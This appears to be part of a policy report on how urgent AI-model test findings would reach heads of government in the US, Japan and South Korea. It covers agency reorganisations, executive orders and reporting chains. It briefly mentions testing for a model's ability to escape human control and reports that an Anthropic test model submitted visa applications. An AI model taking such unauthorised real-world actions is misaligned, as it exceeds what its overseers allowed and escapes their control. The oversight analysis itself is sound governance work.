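It is doubtful that any president received such a report. The first was due six months after Donald Trump replaced Biden and about seven weeks after the centre changed its name and priorities. NIST mentioned no such report in its December 2025 description of the centre's work or its March 2026 briefing for advisers. The omission is weak evidence, since a report could be classified or confidential. In December NIST did list "reports, briefings, and memos on the AI landscape" among the centre's products, but did not name their readers.

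### The TRAINS Taskforce

Four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the centre set up a taskforce with other parts of government. Its name, TRAINS, stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
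- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The centre chairs the taskforce. The other agencies contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests with the centre and join it in trying to break models' safeguards. NIST provides infrastructure on which the NSA, Homeland Security and the Energy Department can test models for weaknesses in each agency's field. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

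The taskforce is a form of cooperation, as in Britain, and adds no step to the line of command. On this report's scale, it counts as having written terms for sharing work and findings. The centre chairs its meetings, but that does not let it give the NSA orders.

NIST (2026) listed three goals for the taskforce, including distributing findings to important partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". This creates other possible paths to the President. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the Defense Secretary could take a serious cyber result to the White House even if the Commerce Secretary did nothing.

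The phrase about mission space could also cover very different uses. A test showing that a model can break into a hardened network is a warning to CISA, which defends civilian systems. The NSA also has to break into foreign networks, so its staff might see the same result partly as an opportunity. They would have less reason than CISA to want the finding published quickly or the developer to remove the ability.

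How far a finding goes also depends on who attends. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, sent an applied research psychologist and the head of its generative AI investment, according to PNNL (2024). Researchers like these can judge a test result well, but they do not normally brief cabinet members. To take a finding further, each would have to persuade a superior who had not seen the test.

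### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the centre poorly because the centre had no power to regulate anyone.

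Much of the centre's work survived. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the centre would stay within NIST, remain industry's primary contact for testing, sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

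Lutnick's list omitted some earlier tasks. In 2024 Biden had asked for tests to address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. Kelly had wanted the centre to work on watermarks that would distinguish artificial from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

Lutnick's statement also omitted "system autonomy", a model's ability to act without human direction, which Biden's memorandum had named alongside cyber, biological and chemical risks. This less obvious omission may matter more for urgent findings. The words "such as" in the statement left the director free to keep testing for autonomy, but a director who wanted to spend scarce money on a risk such as a model's ability to escape human control could no longer cite an explicit instruction from the Secretary. The requirement that risks be "demonstrable" could also count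 against work on dangers not yet seen outside a laboratory.

Lutnick also gave the centre the job of assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and tracking international competition. It would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help secure American dominance of international standards.

The statement also required the centre to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most of this was not new, since TRAINS already included the three departments and the NSA. But the statement extended the centre's contacts to all the intelligence agencies and gave it a named counterpart in the White House. Lutnick described these relations as coordination and did not change the line of command. A few days later,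 Burkhardt told NIST's advisers that the centre would continue to operate within the agency (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre more work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* counted seventeen "taskings" in the plan, on subjects from national security tests to voluntary standards. These were orders in this report's sense, because they came from the President, who heads the line of command. NIST also reported that the centre had close partnerships with the intelligence community.

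By March 2026 the centre's stated aims were mostly about promoting and protecting American AI. Its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five: help AI spread through the American economy, encourage its adoption abroad, track competition with China, support secure use, and protect American AI from adversaries. His presentation also included testing for dangerous capabilities as part of the centre's work, but not as one of the five aims. A director with these aims might hesitate to raise an alarm about a leading American model just as a Chinese competitor was catching up. Britain's institute had a similar conflict when the official above its director was also responsible for promoting AI, but in the American case the conflict was inside the centre itself.

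The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists Lutnick's tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Who sees the results

The centre signed its first developer agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also followed Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

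The March presentation gives the clearest public account of what such agreements allow. Memoranda of understanding gave the centre privileged access to models before and after release. Developers waived the terms of service that normally forbid customers to try to get around safeguards, so that testers could do so. The centre shared results confidentially to help improve safeguards and testing methods. It also had memoranda with the British institute and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. NIST did not specify which terms applied to which partner, so it is unclear whether the British institute also received results on American models.

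The centre's own testers and any participating evaluators from other agencies are the first people in the US government to see a result. Members of TRAINS presumably see at least some findings too, since they give feedback on the tests. When testing is classified, only people with the right clearance see the results.

NIST's announcement of the agreements does not require anyone to tell the NIST director, the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Adviser about a result. The NIST director and the Commerce Secretary can ask for it as the centre director's superiors, but only if they know it exists. A specialist at the NSA could easily find out before the Commerce Secretary that an unreleased model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

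The public sees much less. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the only two evaluation reports NIST had named in its March presentation were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Publishing them served the AI Action Plan, which asked for studies of political bias and censorship in Chinese models. Keeping results on American models confidential makes sense, because a company would be less willing to submit an unreleased model if its weaknesses might appear in the press.

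Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that on 11 May, six days after the announcement of the May agreements was released, the link to it on the Commerce Department's website no longer worked. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions about it.

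## Answering to the White House and the security agencies: the United States since April 2026

The US centre still formally reports to the Commerce Department through NIST. According to press accounts, White House officials have bypassed both since April 2026 by removing a director, telling the centre to stop publishing and asking some of its staff to report to them. In June President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding when a model's hacking abilities call for special treatment, and withdrew the 2024 memorandum that had connected the centre with the National Security Adviser. Trump's orders are public, but nearly everything known about the centre's dealings with the White House comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

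### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House abruptly asked the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only a few days after he started. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press also reported in November that the director had lost his job within days of getting it.

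Trump heads the line of command, so his staff could remove a director on his behalf without breaking any rule. But in 2024 the Commerce Secretary chose the centre's leaders. A director who knows the White House can dismiss him within a week will probably consider its reaction before raising an alarm, whoever his formal superior is. If the officials were right about the motive, a warning about a company the White House favours could be especially hard to give.

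The next director, Chris Fall, had worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while the administration looked for a permanent one, and he still held both jobs in November.

Because Raman runs both the centre and NIST, a finding could now go from the testers to Raman and then straight to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, one step fewer than before. But the centre is a tiny part of NIST, and Raman has the rest to run too. If a tester gets an alarming result on a Friday evening, a full-time director is more likely to look at it that night. Testers also no longer have a second person to call if Raman is slow to act.

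The White House may have gained a share in running the centre in the same month as the first dismissal. On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters summary of an article in The Information, a technology news site. It said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, coordinates cyber policy for the President.

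The Information attributed its account of the invitation to one unnamed senior official in Lutnick's department, who had a reason to present the White House's growing role as Lutnick's idea rather than as a loss of control. An unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick invited the co-managers in April and the arrangement then worked badly. Neither official explained who would prevail if Lutnick disagreed with Kratsios or Cairncross.

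### The halt to publication

In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. The centre could continue to test models and work with other agencies. The same sources said the announcement of the May agreements with developers had disappeared because White House officials told the centre to take it down until the order was ready.

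People inside the administration disagreed about this. Some resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could delay new models whoever was in charge of it. OpenAI, whose models the centre examines, defended it and wanted it to have more money and responsibilities. Analysts told the Journal that developers might fear longer delays if security officials judged their models. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and described AI policy as the work of the whole government, but the Journal quoted no denial from her.

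If the Journal's sources are right, Cairncross controlled what the centre published, although he is not one of its formal superiors and had no documented right to command it. Staff could hardly treat his instruction as optional, because the White House had removed their director two months earlier.

The halt also outlasted the order's main deadline, and perhaps its own stated reason. Officials had until 1 August to create a framework for testing models, and they finished on time, according to an Axios report cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing.

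It is unclear how much the public has lost. The only two assessments NIST named in March were about DeepSeek, so the centre may have published little about American models even before June. But as a civilian body it was free to share findings with outside researchers, and analysts doubted that this would continue if security agencies gained more control. The halt also meant that findings could no longer reach the President through the newspapers if other routes failed.

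The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August, but did not name the members who asked or report any answer. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration a related question about how it decides to limit access to advanced models. The administration had forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the government. The senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days.

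The centre cannot restrict a model, but the department above it can. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, according to Financial Express. Lutnick therefore matters more for urgent findings than his distance from the President suggests, because he may be able to act on a warning that reaches him, at least by restricting a model's release abroad.

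### Who decides under the June order

Trump signed the executive order behind these changes, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, after shelving a nearly identical draft in late May. The White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign that draft, but cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

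In section 3, Trump gave his officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models. He divided the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmarks and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury Secretary; the Defense Secretary, through the NSA director; the Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of the cyber defence agency CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's assistant for science and technology; the Commerce Secretary, through the NIST director |
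| Determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director; the President's assistant for science and technology; the CISA director; other defence officials as appropriate |
| Submit a model | The developer, if it wants to | Nobody |
| Choose "trusted partners" who get the model early | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

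The Commerce Department only has to be available for advice on the benchmarks and the framework, and has no role in the determination. Trump did not name the centre in the order, although testing unreleased models was its main work. It can still contribute through the NIST director, who has also been the centre's acting director since the summer.

The order strengthened Cairncross's position considerably. It gives him a say in both the design of the process and the determination, and in the design he represents Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. This may explain why he felt able to give the centre instructions the following week. The Journal described the order as a win for him and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, both of whom had wanted security to count for more in model testing. Bessent's interest would also explain why the Treasury, which has no obvious expertise in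 testing AI, leads the list of departments.

The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA director to make the determination, but several are easy to guess. The benchmarks are classified and concern only hacking. The NSA breaks into foreign networks itself, so its experts can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. Biden had also assigned the agency classified cyber tests in 2024. As with TRAINS, the drawback is that the NSA may value an ability that other agencies would rather see removed.

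It is not entirely clear what the NSA director decides. Trump told the three departments to determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", then assigned "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, this means the director sets one threshold for all models, and someone else could decide whether a particular model has crossed it. In practice the NSA will probably do both, since its staff know the secret benchmarks.

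#### What the 30 days cover

Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. These partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. A public release could come later, so the government may have access more than 30 days before the general public does.

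But 30 days is a maximum, and participation is voluntary. A developer could offer as little time as the six days in the hospital case and still comply with the order. It could also release the model whatever the testers found, because section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

The access period applies to covered models, but the NSA cannot easily tell whether a model is covered without testing it first. The order lets developers "engage the Federal Government" on that question while a model is in development, but does not specify what they must hand over. A developer could supply the whole model for a preliminary test, or only its own test results.

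#### No duty to tell the President

Section 3 does not require anyone to tell the President about a finding. The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order lists no other recipients. The NSA director must consult Cairncross and the President's science assistant, so two people close to Trump should learn of a very capable model. They can then decide whether to tell him.

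This is still closer to a defined urgent route than anything else Trump has published. The threshold could serve as the trigger and the NSA director as the sender. Trump's staff would have to add the President as a recipient, a time limit and someone to call if Cairncross did not answer. The route would also have to cover more dangers, because a model that could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon would not cross a threshold based on hacking.

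The framework may already contain some of these details, but the administration has not published it. As of August, it had not disclosed the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). CNA noted that the centre "plays a role" in the framework but did not describe that role. The centre may therefore have more to do than the order suggests, and officials may have agreed on a way to reach Trump quickly, but a tester or developer who hasn't seen the framework cannot rely on either.

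### The end of Biden's memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Journal reported that a section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not name the centre anywhere. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, from the Secretary of State to the director of the federal personnel office, but not to the Commerce Secretary.

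The new memorandum replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, officially numbered National Security Memorandum-25. In section 3(f), Trump "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies* also reported that he was rescinding Biden's policy.

The centre therefore lost its only written channel to the National Security Adviser, and other agencies no longer have to send it their results. The practical loss may be small, since the centre may never have sent the yearly report Biden wanted. The centre is also still industry's main contact for testing under Lutnick's 2025 statement, but he can change that with another press release.

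Trump gave related work to the security agencies:

- The NSA's AI Security Center, with the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs, had 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint red-team exercises.
- The Defense Secretary, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They had to send them to the President's science assistant and the National Cyber Director for review.

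These tasks only partly overlap with the centre's. The partnerships are meant to protect American models from theft and sabotage, and the testing methods are for systems that the government uses. An agency can make sure that a model works reliably for soldiers without asking what a criminal could do with it. Neither task replaces the duty in Biden's memorandum to warn the National Security Adviser about an unreleased model.

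The memorandum's one precise duty to inform the White House concerns contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who makes an exception must personally report it in writing to the National Security Adviser and the President's science assistant within 30 days. The memorandum could have included a similar rule for dangerous test results, naming a sender, a recipient and a deadline in hours.

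The administration may have considered AI emergencies. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as the preparation for, detection of and recovery from failures, data leaks and attacks that affect AI systems, but the phrase does not appear again in the public text. The drafters may have cut a provision and forgotten to remove the definition, or they may have needed it for the classified annex that Trump ordered within 90 days. If the annex contains a route for urgent findings, only people with the right clearance can follow it, and some of the centre's testers may not have that clearance.

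### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a new body to coordinate the government's work on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduced his post on Truth Social, the social media platform he owns. He named four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies
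- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

All four keep their other jobs, and none comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. Clayton, a lawyer without a background in technology, had become intelligence director only in August. But as the President's principal intelligence adviser, he has good reason to see Trump often, so a finding that reached him could get to the President quickly.

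Trump's post is the nearest thing to a public founding document for the Force. Its members also adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. A day later the White House had still released no detailed information about the body, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* noted, and descriptions of the charter came from media reports. In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the Force, but the AP report did not mention an executive order. The Force's line to Trump is firm in that he announced it himself, but he could change it with another post.

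According to these reports, Clayton chairs the Force and the other three leaders are vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. A body with so many senior people could be a good audience for a warning, but could also be difficult to convene on a weekend.

#### The report due in February

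The charter gives the Force 120 days to send Trump a report on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of too much regulation. The deadline is 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter's adoption.

The Force has also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. Gold lists three areas for the study: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last area could bring back the subject of a model's ability to act without human direction, which Lutnick left out of the centre's instructions in 2025.

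The part of the Force's work most relevant to urgent findings is its review of incident reporting. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports that the Force must examine how companies and agencies now report breaches, hacks and similar events, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Under its charter, the Force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Michael will build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of such events, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

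Before the system was in place, the Force's leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. But participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. A company that wants to comply therefore has no public deadline to meet. It might reasonably investigate for several days before notifying anyone, and then find that Clayton considers this a delay.

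Even a good reporting system for companies would cover events that have already happened but not a government tester's finding about what a model could do. The procedures that Narayan promised in Britain would leave the same gap. Michael could easily extend his system to such findings by adding the centre and the NSA to the list of senders.

Some members of Congress already turn to the Force on AI safety. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. They did not address the letter to Lutnick, although Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees his Commerce Department.

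#### A third name for the centre

The centre's latest name has the same origin as the Force's. On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications. CAISI then became CAISSI. According to STL.News, the order applies only to material without a basis in statute. Lutnick had given the centre its previous name by press release, so the new one did not need a vote in Congress.

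The new name may confuse people outside the United States, where "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

### The formal chain and the reported one

In October The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It did not name the three. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The Associated Press published its account of informal reporting to a White House office four weeks later.

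The two reports may describe the same arrangement. The White House probably did ask for some kind of reporting, since The Information relied on serving officials and the Associated Press on two former ones. But The Information described a planned move of three people under two named superiors, while the Associated Press did not name the office or say how many people were involved. The word "informally" suggests that the officials may have stayed in their Commerce Department posts. The Associated Press's sources had left government and knew about conversations that were still going on, so the arrangement may have changed since.

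| Step | Formal chain | What supports it | Reported chain | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers answer to | Arvind Raman, acting director of the centre | Written terms | Presumably the centre's three senior officials, names undisclosed | Press report only |
| Next superior | Raman again, as head of NIST | Written terms | Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross | Press report only; unnamed sources |
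| Next superior | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Statute | Possibly Susie Wiles, chief of staff | A guess from Cairncross's role in the June order |
| Head of government | Donald Trump | The Constitution | Donald Trump | Custom |

The reported chain is no shorter than the formal one, but Kratsios and Cairncross work on AI or cyber policy every day and have offices close to the President's. Lutnick is also responsible for trade, the census and weather forecasts. Cairncross would probably understand a result about hacking faster than Lutnick, and would know whom to tell.

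The two chains together could be worse than either one alone. Suppose the Friday tester works at the centre and tells one of the three senior officials, who calls Cairncross. If nobody tells Raman, Lutnick does not learn about a model whose export he might have been able to restrict. If she tells Raman instead, he may not pass the finding to the White House, assuming it already knows because three of his officials report there. Britain had a similar problem when Ian Hogarth answered to two superiors, but a public notice at least named both.

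The NSA's role does not solve this problem. Its director must consult Cairncross about the threshold for covered models, but the June order does not require the centre to send its own results to the NSA. A result showing that the model could also design a pathogen would fall outside the order.

Congress could strengthen the formal chain. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, twice its present budget. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Kratsios agreed at a hearing in July that it could use more resources, and said the government struggles to recruit testers who can earn far more in industry. More money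 would help the centre find dangers, and a statute would make it harder to abolish. Neither would stop White House officials from directing its staff informally, unless Congress also specified who may give them orders.

The bill's prospects are uncertain because Congress is about to change hands. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. Its members would use their own contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened, then inform Congress.

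## Answering through a host agency: Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea each put their AI safety institute inside an older public agency. The institute's staff belong to that agency, which answers to a ministry, while a separate council sets national AI policy. The head of government chairs the council in both countries, but the councils have met only every few months, mostly to approve plans, so an urgent finding would normally have to go through the host agency and a minister.

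### Japan's institute and its host

Japan founded its institute on 14 February 2024 and put the secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a state body that is legally separate from the ministries that supervise it. Japan chose IPA partly because the agency already had a security centre that handled information about AI, according to Kenji Hiramoto's *当日寄せられたご質問と回答* (2024), a set of answers to a seminar audience by one of the institute's deputy directors.

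The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency supervise IPA, but AISI Japan also describes itself as a joint body of 12 ministries and five technical institutions. According to its July 2026 slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, the ministries tell the institute the government's AI safety policy, and it reports its plans and results to them. Some of their officials sit on its steering committee or work at the institute on secondment.

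The institute therefore gets its policy from twelve ministries, although only two of them supervise its host. If the ministries disagree, the institute's secretariat can ask for help from Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy between ministries. The slides place the institute's director within IPA but do not specify whether IPA's president can order her to run or stop a test.

The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. Her industry experience may help the institute understand how companies use AI. But on the Friday evening of the hospital case, a tester might have to try to reach her at Sompo, or call one of her deputies, who include the head of the secretariat.

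In 2024 the institute had about 25 people and little reason to raise an alarm. In his 2024 talk *AI 規制について*, Hiramoto described it as a behind-the-scenes organisation that gives the government technical support. Most of the work on the 2026 slides is guides for others, on subjects such as red-teaming, data quality and responding to incidents caused by AI systems.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted the institute to do much more. Its emergency proposal of December 2025, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, called for developers around the world to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. The party took the British institute as its benchmark and suggested that other agencies and private bodies help until the Japanese one had built up its own testing capacity. The institute probably had few capability findings of its own at that point, so an urgent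 warning was more likely to reach it from abroad, perhaps through the international network of such institutes, which Britain coordinates.

### Security officials on the institute's committees

Two committees connect the institute with the rest of the government. One is a liaison meeting where senior officials from the ministries work out AI safety policy. Its founding rules, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議設置要綱* (2024), give seats to officials from the police, the Defence Ministry, the government's cyber security centre and the National Security Secretariat (NSS). The NSS is the permanent staff of the National Security Council, which the Prime Minister chairs.

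The rules set no schedule and no procedure for urgent business. The first meeting, on 29 February 2024, lasted 35 minutes. The third, which Japan's Cabinet Office recorded in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025), took place almost thirteen months later.

The other committee, a steering committee chaired by Murakami, is more useful for this purpose. It discusses how the institute operates, and its rules, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), provide for a meeting about once a month. A working-level group meets about once a week. The steering committee's members include mid-ranking officials from the NSS and the cyber security centre. The centre's successor, the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), now takes part in the institute's work.

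This ties the institute more closely to a national security council than the public British documents do, or the American ones since Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum. An NSS official who hears about an alarming result can tell superiors who have regular access to the Prime Minister. But the committee rules do not require the institute to report test results to the NSS, or the NSS to pass them on, and they do not give the NSS or the NCO power to command the institute. Even a weekly meeting could be too slow. If the working-level group had met on the Friday afternoon, a few hours before the hospital result came in, its next regular meeting would fall the day after the model's release.

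Hisashi Matsumoto may be the best-placed person to handle a finding about hacking. In July 2026 he was minister for cyber security and also Digital Minister, which made him one of the ministers above IPA, the institute's host. He told his colleagues that the NCO was leading Project YATA-Shield, in which the government uses several AI models to look for weaknesses in its important computer systems. Matsumoto could take a warning from IPA to the Prime Minister and the cyber defenders at the same time. It is less clear who would handle a finding about biological weapons.

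### The Prime Minister's AI headquarters

In June 2025 Japan adopted a law to promote the development and use of AI. The law (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, English edition on the government's Japanese Law Translation site) set up the AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. Its tasks are to draft the national AI plan, promote the plan's implementation and coordinate other important AI policies.

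The law does not mention the institute, so it gives it neither a seat nor a duty to report. The closest provision is Article 25, which allows the headquarters to ask the heads of incorporated administrative agencies for documents, opinions and explanations. The headquarters could use this power to question IPA's president about a test. But someone there would first have to know there was something to ask about, and the article does not require IPA to volunteer information.

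Japan's Cabinet Office handles the headquarters' business, and the minister for AI strategy presents the agenda. The first meeting took 20 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025). The fifth, on 10 July 2026, ran from 8:35 to 8:45 a.m. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第５回）議事概要* (2026), contain contributions from fifteen people, most of them several sentences long, so the ministers probably submitted some in writing. The ministers approved the second national AI plan without changes. Nobody from the institute or IPA was on the attendance list.

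The headquarters met five times in its first ten months, to formally approve work that officials had already done. Much of that work happens one level down, in a promotion council that the minister for AI strategy chairs. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025) lists officials from the NSS and the NCO among the council's members. The chair may add members or invite anyone else whose presence is necessary. Kimi Onoda, the minister in July 2026, could therefore bring in Murakami to explain a result, and most of the right people would be there. But Onoda would have to hear about the result first, and she heads neither METI nor the Digital Agency.

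Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi at least knows the institute. As science minister, she attended the first liaison meeting, two weeks after the institute was founded (Japan's Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨*, 2024). At the July meeting of the headquarters, she promised to strengthen the institute and review the AI law so that the government could assess highly capable models itself. That review would be a good opportunity to write down who must tell her about a dangerous result.

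### South Korea's institute and the science ministry

South Korea's host is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* reports that Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced in May 2024 that an AI safety institute would open there. It opened that November. Jung (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited in 2026 and found the institute testing Korean and foreign models for hacking ability, national security risks and autonomous behaviour by agents. These tests are the most likely to produce an urgent finding.

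ETRI answers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, probably through the National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST). The NST works with the country's state-funded laboratories, and its chair reports to the ministry on their plans, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI연구소 6월 대전 개소…'AI 연구동료' 시범운영*. An alarming result could therefore pass through the institute's director, ETRI's president and the NST before it reached the minister. The director and the president would understand it easily, but the NST's chair is responsible for research in many fields and may have less reason to treat an AI test result as urgent.

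The minister also has a more direct connection to the safety institute through the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. The Act has an article on the institute, Article 12 in the English edition from KLRI (2026), the state's legislation research institute. The British and Japanese institutes and the US centre have no such article. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act called for the science minister to establish, designate or operate a safety institute to study and analyse AI risks. A minister who operates an institute can presumably ask its director for a result without waiting for ETRI or the NST to send it up.

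The Act makes the institute harder to abolish but may not give it much power. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, proposed amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test models already in use and publish its findings, so ITIF evidently thought the article did not clearly allow this. In November 2025 the ministry put rules on the institute's designation and operation into a draft decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. The government can change a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so the decree may be the easiest place to add a duty to report urgent findings.

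The ministry's spending shows its priorities. Park (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported a 224-fold gap between the budget for AI safety and the budget for performance and infrastructure. The figures came from Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party.

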